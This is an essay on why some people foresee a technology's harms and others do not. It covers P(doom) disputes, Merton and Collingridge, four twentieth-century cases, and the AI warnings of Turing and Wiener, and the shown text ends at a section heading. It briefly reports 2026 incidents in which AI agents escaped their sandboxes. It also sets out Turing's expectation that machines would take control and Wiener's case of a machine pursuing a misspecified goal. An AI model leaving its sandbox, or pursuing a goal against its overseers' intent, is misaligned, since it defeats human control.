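# Why some researchers and technology critics foresee the consequences of AI and others do not

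## What it means to foresee a consequence

People who know the same facts about a technology often reach opposite views of where it will lead. Scholars have studied why since at least the 1930s, and the disagreement over artificial intelligence (AI) is unusually wide. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a comparable and permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) at 99%. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now at his own company, AMI Labs, puts it at effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the two views and surveys 111 AI experts to find out what explains such a gap. LeCun still has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*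 (Forlini, 2026).

People call such a figure a P(doom), but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, at the AI company Anthropic. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he gave a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. His estimate covers only extinction, and only within that decade. Other people give no date, include futures in which humans survive but permanently lose control, or assume that someone will build superhuman AI. Two published numbers may therefore differ partly because people are estimating different things. Yampolskiy and LeCun would probably still disagree under any of these definitions.

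Missing information is not a simple explanation for the gap either. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), whose title refers to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported LeCun's response to several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) went beyond their limits. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers run untrusted software. In his view, the remedy is a better sandbox. Someone who fears losing control of AI can accept every detail of that account and still ask why the agents left the sandboxes.

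A person foresees something if they expect it and it later happens. Nobody has yet foreseen an AI catastrophe, or the absence of one, because the outcome is still open. For now, people can only expect a catastrophe, warn of one or doubt that it will happen.

### Four steps

Foreseeing what a technology will do to the world takes four steps, and people can part at any of them:

1. Capability: judging what the technology will be able to do, and roughly when.
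2. Effects: working out what follows once people use it.
3. Importance: deciding that those effects matter.
4. Speaking up: saying so to others.

An observer in about 1900 could have correctly judged that cars would become fast and cheap without working out that cheap cars would fill the roads and spread cities across the countryside. Another might have pictured the traffic but thought it unimportant, and a third might have cared a great deal about it but told nobody.

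You can't tell from two people's P(doom) figures which step they disagree on. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, based his 2023 estimate of about 20% partly on a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level ability within a decade and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying those two gives over 25%, so his other inputs presumably lowered the figure. Someone who shares Bengio's 50% on capability but sees only a one in a thousand chance that it leads to disaster would arrive at 0.05%, which is 400 times lower than his estimate.

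Whether someone foresees the consequences of AI also depends on which consequence is under discussion. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry's claims, rejects the idea that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) also says that AI already does harm, that many of its risks are real, and that the constant attention to extinction has made matters worse. He therefore doesn't fit well on a scale from optimist to pessimist.

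Speaking up is the step that outsiders see, but silence is weak evidence about what a person expects. Marcus was answering Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had said on television that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus liked that Coxon's public statements shed light on what people inside those companies think. If Marcus is right, some insiders had taken the first three steps and left speaking up to a colleague who quit. Others think speaking up is a mistake. Gold cites the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who called it irresponsible for technologists to spread this kind of fear. Gold adds that most non-technical listeners take a figure like 10% for an expert estimate.

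### Merton's five sources of surprise

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of how anticipation fails in his 1936 article "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Scholars almost unanimously credit the article with starting the sociological debate on the subject, according to Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*. Merton identified five things that keep people from anticipating the results of their deliberate actions.

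The most obvious cause is ignorance. People act on partial knowledge, sometimes because nobody has the rest and sometimes because getting it would take longer than the decision allows. Merton included complexity under ignorance, meaning cases where so many forces interact that no one could trace them all, while Mica lists it separately. Error occurs when the knowledge exists but people misapply it. Its most common form is habit, where people assume that a procedure that worked before will work again, without checking whether the circumstances have changed.

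Two further sources concern what people want. Under what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", someone wants the first result of an action so badly that they never consider the later ones. A company that must release a product this quarter or close may be rational not to think about the next decade. Basic values can have the same effect when people do something because they believe it is right, and so do not ask where it leads. Merton's example was the Protestant work ethic, which made hard work and thrift religious duties. The wealth that these habits produced then eroded people's austerity.

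His last source is prediction itself. Once someone announces a forecast, people respond to it. Marx predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised, and their organising slowed or stopped the process Marx had described.

All five apply to people on either side of the AI argument. A researcher who believes that AI will cure diseases may feel bound to press on without asking what else will follow, and a campaigner who believes that slowing AI down is a duty may not ask what people would lose from a slowdown. But Merton was explaining why people fail to foresee the results of their own actions, not why two well-read observers with no need to hurry arrive at estimates of 99% and zero. His list is also most useful in hindsight, when an investigator can ask what the people involved overlooked.

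### Unintended, unanticipated and dual use

Merton used the word "unanticipated" for consequences that the people who acted did not expect. Most researchers now write "unintended", which describes consequences that people did not aim at but may have expected. If a firm knows that its night-time notifications will keep teenagers awake, and sends them anyway for the advertising revenue, the harm is unintended but anticipated.

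Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) trace this shift in vocabulary in *That's important, but*, an interview study of computer scientists. They quote two scholars, Parvin and Pollock, who argue that loose use of "unintended" allows people "to abdicate responsibility for the perfectly foreseeable consequences of particular decisions". Do and colleagues still choose "unintended" because they want to include effects that researchers could have foreseen and did not address. That choice suits their study, but "unanticipated" is more useful for explaining why some people see a consequence coming and others do not, provided the writer always specifies who did not anticipate it. Developers may be surprised by an effect that people outside the company had been writing about for years.

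Intention is an even poorer guide to the consequences of dual-use technology, which serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. The synthesis of ammonia, for example, is used to make both fertiliser and explosives. The effects of such a technology depend much less on its maker's aims than on what thousands of other people decide to do. Deepfake software, which uses AI to produce convincing fake video, is a recent example. Do and colleagues mention an earlier interview study in which contributors to an open-source deepfake project felt unable to control what others did with their code. Developers in that position can anticipate misuse in general without knowing who will misuse the tool, how often, or whether the good uses will outweigh the bad. Two developers could agree on how the software works and still disagree about its consequences because they have different expectations of how people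 will behave.

### Scoring a warning

To find out who is better at foreseeing consequences, someone has to record four kinds of result. A correct warning is about a harm that occurs, or that would have occurred without precautions. A false alarm is a warning about a harm that would not have occurred even without precautions. A miss is a harm that occurred although the person or group in question had not expected it. A correct dismissal is a judgment that discounted a harm that was never going to occur.

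The difficulty lies in the harms that precautions prevent, which the middle column of the table sets apart.

| | The harm occurred | Precautions prevented the harm | The harm was never going to occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person warned of it | Correct warning | Correct warning that looks like a false alarm | False alarm |
| The person discounted it | Miss | Error that looks like a correct dismissal | Correct dismissal |

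Suppose an engineer warns that a river will flood a town, and the town raises the bank by a metre. If the water later rises above the height of the old bank, the water level shows that she was right, even though the town did not flood. If the river stays low for twenty years, nobody learns much about her judgement, and the people who complained about the expense will feel that they were right. This is another example of Merton's last source, because a warning that people heed can prevent the event that would have confirmed it. A false alarm can also be a sensible warning, since a cheap precaution against a large harm can be worth taking even when the harm is unlikely.

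The table can include only resolved cases, those in which the facts have settled whether the harm came or would have come. AI-caused extinction is not yet one of them. Gold criticizes people who put a probability on it, because nobody has observed such an event and no established field has a record of predicting one. The observation is correct, but it applies to a confident zero as much as to 10% or 99%, since nobody has a record of correctly dismissing extinction by AI either.

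Waiting is of limited help in judging these forecasts. If Hubinger's figure were exactly 10%, he would put the chance of a decade without extinction at 90%, and LeCun would put it near 100%, so such a decade should move an undecided person only slightly towards LeCun's view. A decade without extinction would count heavily against anyone who had predicted a 99% chance of extinction in that time, but a warning without a date can't be tested this way. If extinction did occur, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Evidence about who judges well therefore has to come from older technologies whose effects are known and from narrower claims about AI that have already proved true or false.

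### The Collingridge dilemma

Even if scoring has to wait until the facts are in, waiting that long to act can fail. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

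Control becomes costly through what Collingridge called entrenchment. As a technology spreads, other technologies come to depend on it, until changing one part means changing many. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare the result to a train on a track. They also identify three assumptions behind the dilemma: that development has an early phase and a late one, that the relevant knowledge is missing early on, and that someone such as a government steers the technology from outside. Collingridge was not very specific about where the early phase ends. Liebert and Schmidt doubt that these assumptions hold for much of modern research, in which scientists pursue practical purposes from the start. Outsiders can examine and dispute a purpose long before there are any effects to measure.

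Collingridge himself thought there were ways around the dilemma. Genus and Stirling list his proposals, which include keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that still perform tolerably when people have made mistakes, managing entrenchment, and making experts less dogmatic. A system of many small units, for instance, leaves more room to change course than a system of a few huge ones. These proposals require only that mistakes remain correctable, not that forecasts be accurate. Liebert and Schmidt object that anyone who took his criteria seriously might develop no new technologies.

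The dilemma helps explain the disagreement over AI. Early warnings rest on thin evidence, and skeptics are right to point this out, even when the harm later occurs. How much that should count depends on whether people can repair the damage afterwards. For most technologies they can, with some effort, so waiting for better evidence is a defensible policy. An existential catastrophe is by definition beyond repair. People who think one is likely therefore see no later chance to make corrections, while people who think it far-fetched expect engineers to fix AI's problems as they arise, as with any ordinary technology. The two groups disagree about when to act largely because they expect different outcomes.

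### The people compared

Four groups appear in most of the evidence. AI builders design and train the systems, mostly inside companies. Safety researchers study how these systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Technology critics are writers and scholars who study how a technology affects people, institutions and power rather than how well it performs. One example is the political theorist Langdon Winner, whom Do and colleagues quote as holding that technology "embodies specific forms of power and authority". Generalist forecasters have no special knowledge of AI, but the best of them, known as superforecasters, have a record of accurate short-range predictions across many subjects.

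Each group works most closely on a different step. Builders know most about capability. Safety researchers and critics both study effects, though largely different ones, and critics often argue about which effects should matter. Forecasters are practiced at assigning probabilities to other people's claims. These divisions aren't strict, however. Hubinger is a safety researcher employed by a builder, and LeCun, who has spent his career building AI, is among the firmest doubters of the catastrophe that many other builders say they fear.

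## Who saw the dangers of earlier technologies and who did not

In the twentieth century, people who had much the same facts disagreed about the dangers of nuclear energy, leaded petrol, the refrigerant gases called CFCs, and recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists splice together from different organisms. These disputes are now largely settled. The people who warned about the first three were right, but the epidemics that some biologists feared from recombinant DNA never happened.

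Famous cases are not a fair sample of warnings. The European Environment Agency published two collections of such cases, *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013, and acknowledges that most are "false negatives", in which somebody gave an early warning and nobody acted. Such histories can show how people missed a harm, but not how often warnings turn out to be right.

### Nuclear energy

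By 1933 physicists knew that atomic nuclei hold enormous amounts of energy. At Cambridge, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built a machine that released a little of it by firing protons at lithium and splitting some of the atoms. Each split atom gave out much more energy than the proton had carried in. But nearly all the protons missed, so the machine used far more energy than it released.

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, ran the laboratory where they worked. In September 1933 he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine", according to the *Times* report that Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints. This was correct for proton beams. His biographer A. S. Eve quotes him making a much broader claim, that people were unlikely ever to control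 atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

Rutherford had reason to be careful about the word "ever". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account of the meeting in *Nature*, reports that he recalled how Lord Kelvin, the most eminent British physicist of the previous generation, had read Rutherford's book on radioactivity and still refused to believe that one element could turn into another. Rutherford also discussed the neutron, a particle that James Chadwick had discovered the year before. It has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it.

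The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford privately took the prospect seriously and talked it down in public to delay a terrible weapon. If so, he took the first three steps of foresight and deliberately skipped the last, which is speaking up. Rutherford could have made the moonshine remark whether or not he believed it, so it is poor evidence of what he expected.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled that the idea of a chain reaction came to him as he crossed Southampton Row. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of those could strike another atom, and the reaction would keep itself going. Starting from one neutron, 80 doublings would produce about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford had considered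 the energy needed to produce each hit, but in a chain reaction each hit supplies the particles for the next ones.

Szilard could also picture where this might lead, because in 1932 he had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

Szilard's patent is less impressive than the legend suggests. The historian Alex Wellerstein worked through it on his blog, Restricted Data, and concluded that it described neither a bomb nor, really, a reactor. Szilard knew of no element that behaved as he needed. Most of the scheme relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had shown to exist, and on reactions that would each trigger only one more. An early draft mentioned uranium and thorium as possible fuels, but Szilard removed that passage from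 the final version. His favourite candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because physicists were using a wrong figure for the mass of helium.

In 1934 Szilard was asking his colleagues to believe in a process that no experiment had shown, so their indifference was reasonable. Wellerstein went further in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, telling Grace in 2014 that British physicists had perhaps been accurate in seeing Szilard as "kind of a crank". Szilard tried and failed to raise £2,000 for a systematic search through the elements. He tested a few himself without success, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work.

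That same month, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium splits when a neutron hits it. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his withdrawal. Like almost everyone else, he had not foreseen fission, but five years of thinking had given him a list of what to check next, starting with whether a splitting uranium atom releases more neutrons.

Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, had the same thought independently. According to one account, he estimated the size of the hole that a kilogram of exploding uranium would make in Manhattan. When Szilard sent word that physicists should keep such work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard and another Columbia physicist, Isidor Rabi, asked him why. Fermi said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied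 that 10% is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

Everyone in that office accepted the 10% figure. Fermi treated it as a reason to carry on as usual and Rabi treated it as a reason for alarm, so they agreed about the physics but disagreed about importance, the third of the four steps. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely event, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the event would happen and taking precautions. Hubinger's estimate for AI, more than 10%, can provoke the same two reactions.

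Experiments soon removed part of the uncertainty. In March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn found in one afternoon that fission releases neutrons, using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with a borrowed $2,000. Fermi's group found the same. They estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

Szilard then tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the attempt from letters and interviews. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority, and leading British physicists promised their support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, yet he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back results. Only Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris still had to be persuaded.

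The French refused the request for secrecy. Joliot believed in open science, and his team needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. They had also read an American news release which wrongly implied that a laboratory in Washington had already announced their discovery. The request seemed to lack authority, because it came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and Fermi had not mentioned secrecy when he wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard's first letter. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

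On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed. A year later Szilard's persistence did help keep a different result secret. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and the head of the Columbia physics department asked them not to publish the figure. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it.

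Joliot's team and Bohr also had reasonable grounds for their doubts about the bomb. In early 1939 physicists pictured it as many tons of natural uranium, and Weart says the doubters were entirely correct about a bomb of that kind. They did not anticipate two other routes, which physicists worked out in 1940: separating the rare isotope uranium-235, and making plutonium in a reactor. The United States used uranium-235 in the Hiroshima bomb and plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb.

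The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, commissioned the researcher Katja Grace to check whether Szilard had really predicted a dangerous technology and reduced the danger. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives her conclusions, which nobody had separately vetted. She credits Szilard with several important and successful predictions. She concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may have mattered little because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons. Szilard also arranged for Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. The letter led to a committee, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of American work. Wellerstein told Grace that a British report in 1941 gave the decisive push.

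Wellerstein is more generous about the wartime worry, shared by Szilard, Bohr and the American science administrator Vannevar Bush, that a secret weapon in one country's hands would drive others to build their own. He says they were truly visionary about this. They had to predict how governments would behave, which they could not have learned from any discovery in physics.

### Leaded petrol

People knew that lead was poisonous long before the 1920s. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (2013), a chapter of the European Environment Agency's second volume, trace the knowledge back to Roman times. Writing about lead, Benjamin Franklin expressed concern at "how long a useful truth may be known and exist" before people accept it and put it into practice. David Gee quotes the passage in slides published by CCCEP (2015), a British research centre for climate economics.

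In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, the premature burning of fuel that wastes power and damages engines. The additive went on sale in 1923. In 1924, workers who made it began to hallucinate and die. According to Gee's slides, about fifteen ended up in straitjackets. Midgley, who had suffered lead poisoning himself, washed his hands in the liquid in front of reporters to show that it was safe.

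The deaths proved that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill, but not how breathing tiny amounts of lead from exhaust for years would affect the public. The US Surgeon General called a one-day conference on this question in Washington in May 1925.

Alice Hamilton of Harvard, who had spent years investigating lead poisoning in factories, told the meeting that a company might control conditions inside a plant but not everywhere outside it. That spring, Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who specialized in poisonous gases, had predicted that lead poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol, and many cars would depend on it, before the public and the government noticed. Collingridge described this kind of entrenchment more than fifty years later.

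The other side included Midgley, company executives, and Robert Kehoe, a young Cincinnati physician who studied the additive for its makers. Kehoe argued that such a valuable material should not be thrown away because of opinions. He said the companies would stop selling it if someone produced facts showing a real hazard to the public, but would continue until then. This position, which the environmental scientist Jerome Nriagu later called the Kehoe paradigm, put the burden of proof on those who feared harm.

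Kehoe's rule had some merit in 1925. Nobody could point to a driver or pedestrian poisoned by leaded exhaust, and more efficient engines were a large and certain benefit. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, and reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. But it added that widespread use might make conditions more dangerous, and it asked for further studies.

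The government did not carry out those studies. For the next four decades, most of the research came from Kehoe's own laboratory, funded by the companies that made and sold the additive. The people best placed to produce the proof his rule required were therefore working for companies that would be harmed by it. Waiting also made the proof harder to find. To show that lead harms people, a researcher needs to compare those who have absorbed it with those who have not, and by the 1950s almost everyone in industrial countries had absorbed some. Kehoe found lead in people who had never worked with it and took this to be natural.

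Clair Patterson challenged Kehoe from another field, geochemistry. He had measured the age of the Earth and needed lead-free samples, but he kept finding contamination everywhere. In 1965 he argued that a typical American carried about a hundred times the natural level of lead. Patterson used preindustrial levels as his baseline instead of the contemporary levels Kehoe had used.

From 1976 to 1980, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third as American refiners used less lead. In 1979 Herbert Needleman, the co-author of the European chapter, found that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. He was a leading participant in the dispute the chapter recounts, which is a reason to read it with care, but many later studies supported his finding. Most rich countries phased out leaded petrol for cars by the early 2000s. Algeria, the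 last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

Henderson's forecast was therefore right in its details. He and Kehoe differed mainly in how they interpreted the absence of identified victims, more than in how much they knew about lead. Hamilton and Henderson were thinking about a slow poison that millions of people would absorb and that doctors would not easily notice, and for such a poison, that absence is weak evidence of safety. Kehoe treated it as the best evidence available. He also worked for the manufacturers, and we can't tell from the record how much of his conclusion came from his reasoning and how much from his employment.

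### CFCs

Midgley also led the development of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1928. Refrigerators then used gases that were toxic or flammable. CFCs were neither, and in 1930 Midgley demonstrated this to chemists by inhaling one and gently blowing out a candle with it. CFCs passed every safety test that anyone thought to apply, and manufacturers later used them in aerosol cans too.

The two main positions in the early history of the ozone problem started from the same measurements, so this is the closest of the four cases to a controlled comparison. James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, had invented a detector sensitive enough to find a few molecules of a CFC among a trillion molecules of air. He took it on a voyage from Britain to the Antarctic and back in 1971 and 1972, and found the gas everywhere he sampled. In 1973 he and two colleagues reported the results in *Nature*.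 They thought the gases would be useful for tracking how air and water move around the planet, and wrote that the presence of these compounds "constitutes no conceivable hazard".

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about Lovelock's early measurements at a meeting in January 1972. He noticed that the amount of the gas in the air roughly matched everything industry had ever produced, so evidently almost nothing was removing it. He wondered what would eventually happen to the gas, and in late 1973 he and Mario Molina, who had just joined his group, set out to answer that question.

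They went through the possibilities in turn. Rain does not wash CFCs out, because they barely dissolve in water. They do not react with other gases in the lower atmosphere, and the sunlight that reaches the ground is too weak to break them. That left the stratosphere. Some 25 kilometres up, above much of the ozone, ultraviolet light is intense enough to split the molecules and free their chlorine atoms. A free chlorine atom then takes part in two reactions:

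Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine used in the first, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before something else captures it. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. When Rowland and Molina published in June 1974, they estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, so the damage would continue long after people stopped releasing them.

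Lovelock was right that CFCs at a few dozen parts per trillion don't poison anyone who breathes them, and he later regretted not limiting his claim of safety to poisoning. After he had found out where the molecules were, Rowland and Molina asked where they would end up. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them last long enough to reach the stratosphere.

The comparison is not well controlled. Rowland and Molina were chemists with experience of how molecules break apart, and they worked on the problem for months, while Lovelock's remark was an aside in a paper about something else. Rowland and Molina also started when much of the reasoning they needed was already available. Paul Crutzen and Harold Johnston had shown a few years earlier that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in a similar cycle, and Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone were independently working out the chlorine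 cycle, though they were considering rockets and volcanoes as the source rather than CFCs.

DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, said it would stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard. This was close to Kehoe's rule, but now independent scientists were doing the research, and the US government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 without waiting for final proof. The skeptics' position then seemed to improve for several years. As chemists revised the reaction rates, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to 2 to 4% in 1984.

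In 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No researcher had predicted this with a model. Chlorine was destroying the ozone through reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds that form in the polar winter, which Rowland and Molina had not considered. They had foreseen that CFCs would destroy ozone, but not where the worst loss would occur or how sudden it would be. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to restrict the gases, and Rowland, Molina and Crutzen shared a Nobel Prize in 1995.

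### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. At Stanford, Paul Berg planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan in 1971 and telephoned Berg to object. He worried that the bacteria might escape, colonize people and spread a cancer virus. Berg consulted colleagues, could not rule this out, and put off the experiment.

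In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including several inventors of the new methods, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The scientists argued that nobody knew whether these experiments were dangerous, and that a mistake might be irreversible because bacteria reproduce.

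Researchers generally complied with the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the work. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. They wanted sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. The organizers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes off the agenda. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding rules for the research it funded.

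James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter, but at Asilomar he wanted the pause to end, and he later regretted supporting it. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that provisional guidelines would become law. Neither man had evidence of safety that Berg lacked. They gave more weight than he did to the research that rules would delay, and they thought that bacteria carrying a few foreign genes would struggle to compete with wild ones.

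The tests supported the skeptics. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* had lived in flasks for about fifty years and could no longer establish itself in a healthy gut. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that adding foreign genes would not turn it into an epidemic germ. Researchers at the National Institutes of Health then ran one of the experiments people had feared. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the live bacteria to mice, and the mice did not become infected. From 1979 the institutes relaxed the rules in stages, until most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care.

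The feared harm from ordinary cloning experiments was almost certainly never going to occur, even without precautions. If strict containment had been holding back an epidemic, trouble should have appeared once thousands of laboratories dropped it, and none did. There is less evidence about the most dangerous combinations, such as genes for potent toxins, because those stayed under restriction.

Berg's group may still have acted sensibly. The full pause lasted about seven months and affected only some experiments. The later rules were more disruptive because they delayed work on animal viruses and cancer for several years. They also prompted extra research, which helped show that they were too strict.

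### What set those who warned apart

In each case, the people who warned traced the effects further than their colleagues did. Szilard considered what the neutrons from one atom would do to the next. Hamilton and Henderson traced lead from the factory into the street, Rowland and Molina traced a gas from spray cans to the stratosphere, and Berg's group considered whether bacteria could get from the flask into the human gut. The doubters had often answered a narrower question correctly. Rutherford was right about proton beams, and Lovelock was right about toxicity. The difference seems to depend at least as much on how much each person thought the question covered as on the failures of nerve or imagination that the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke would have blamed.

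This habit is the one trait that recurs in all four cases, but one of them was a false alarm, so the habit helps explain who gives a warning more than whose warning is correct. A warning's correctness depended on whether the later steps in its chain of reasoning held. Rowland and Molina could check most of theirs against measured chemistry. The biologists were guessing about survival and infection, in which few of them specialized, and their guesses proved too pessimistic. Szilard's reasoning had a gap in 1934 that he could not fill, and if uranium did not undergo fission, historians would probably remember him, if at all, for patenting something impossible.

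Other explanations fit some cases but not others. Expertise could explain Hamilton, who knew more about lead poisoning than almost anyone alive, but not Rowland and Molina, who were new to atmospheric research. Money probably influenced Kehoe and DuPont, but it can't explain Fermi, who had nothing to gain from doubting a chain reaction, or Berg, who warned about his own experiment. Temperament may have mattered for Szilard. After Hitler took office, he kept two packed suitcases in his Berlin room, and he left on a nearly empty train one day before the Nazis began stopping passengers at the border. He concluded that a person doesn't have to be much cleverer than other people, just one day earlier. But this is one man's account of himself, told many years later, and nothing comparable stands out in Berg or Rowland.

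Fermi, Kehoe and DuPont also wanted to see the danger established before they changed what they were doing, while Szilard, Hamilton and the signatories of the Berg letter wanted evidence of safety first. Waiting for proof of harm leads people to miss harm that is slow and hard to see, as it was with lead. Those who want proof of safety first raise false alarms, and in hindsight it is easy to forget how many there might have been.

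## Early warnings about AI compared with events up to 2026

Mathematicians were warning about intelligent machines before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. The oldest of these warnings are now about seventy-five years old, and events have shown whether parts of them were right. A warning usually contains several claims, about what machines will be able to do, how that will lead to trouble, and sometimes when. Some of these claims can be right even if others are wrong, so each should be judged separately.

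### Turing on machines taking control

In 1951 Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer fifteen years earlier, spoke on a BBC radio discussion programme. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) argued against the common view that nobody can make a machine think for them. He proposed a machine that would learn from a teacher with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Pleasure would tend to reinforce whatever the machine was doing and pain would disrupt it, so the machine would gradually come to behave as the teacher liked.

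Turing thought that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human abilities, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as quoted in the technology magazine Information Age. He gave no date and said little about how this would happen.

Turing did give a date for a smaller claim. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play his imitation game so well that an average questioner, after five minutes of exchanging typed messages, would have no more than a 70% chance of telling it from a human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reports five-minute tests in which questioners picked GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a particular character, as the human 73% of the time. Turing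 was right about what a computer could do, but his date was about 25 years too early. In 1952 a colleague asked him how long it would be before a computer could succeed with no questions barred, and he answered at least a hundred years.

### Wiener's literal-minded machines

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He explained much more fully than Turing how things could go wrong. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, started from a program at IBM that played checkers. A program of this kind gives every position a score, for example:

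score = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (mobility) + w₃ × (command of the board)

In the simplest version, the programmer sets the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and the program chooses the move with the highest score. A learning version occasionally stops to review its past games, works out which weights would have corresponded most closely to winning, and then uses those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who wrote it.

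Wiener accepted that people can probably work out eventually why any machine behaves as it does. But they may do so long after the machine has finished its task. An off switch is of little use if the operator can't tell in time that the machine should be switched off. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he can no longer sense where his limbs are.

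The danger comes from combining that speed with an incomplete instruction. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener's more serious example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win by those rules and destroy the country. This seemed less far-fetched in 1960 than it might now. A president could recall bombers for two or three hours after they took off, whereas the order to fire missiles had to come within minutes and was final (Hong, 2004, *Man and Machine in the 1960s*).

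Wiener concluded that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His argument applies to any fast machine with a badly specified goal, even one that isn't conscious, hostile or smarter than a person.

### Samuel's refutation

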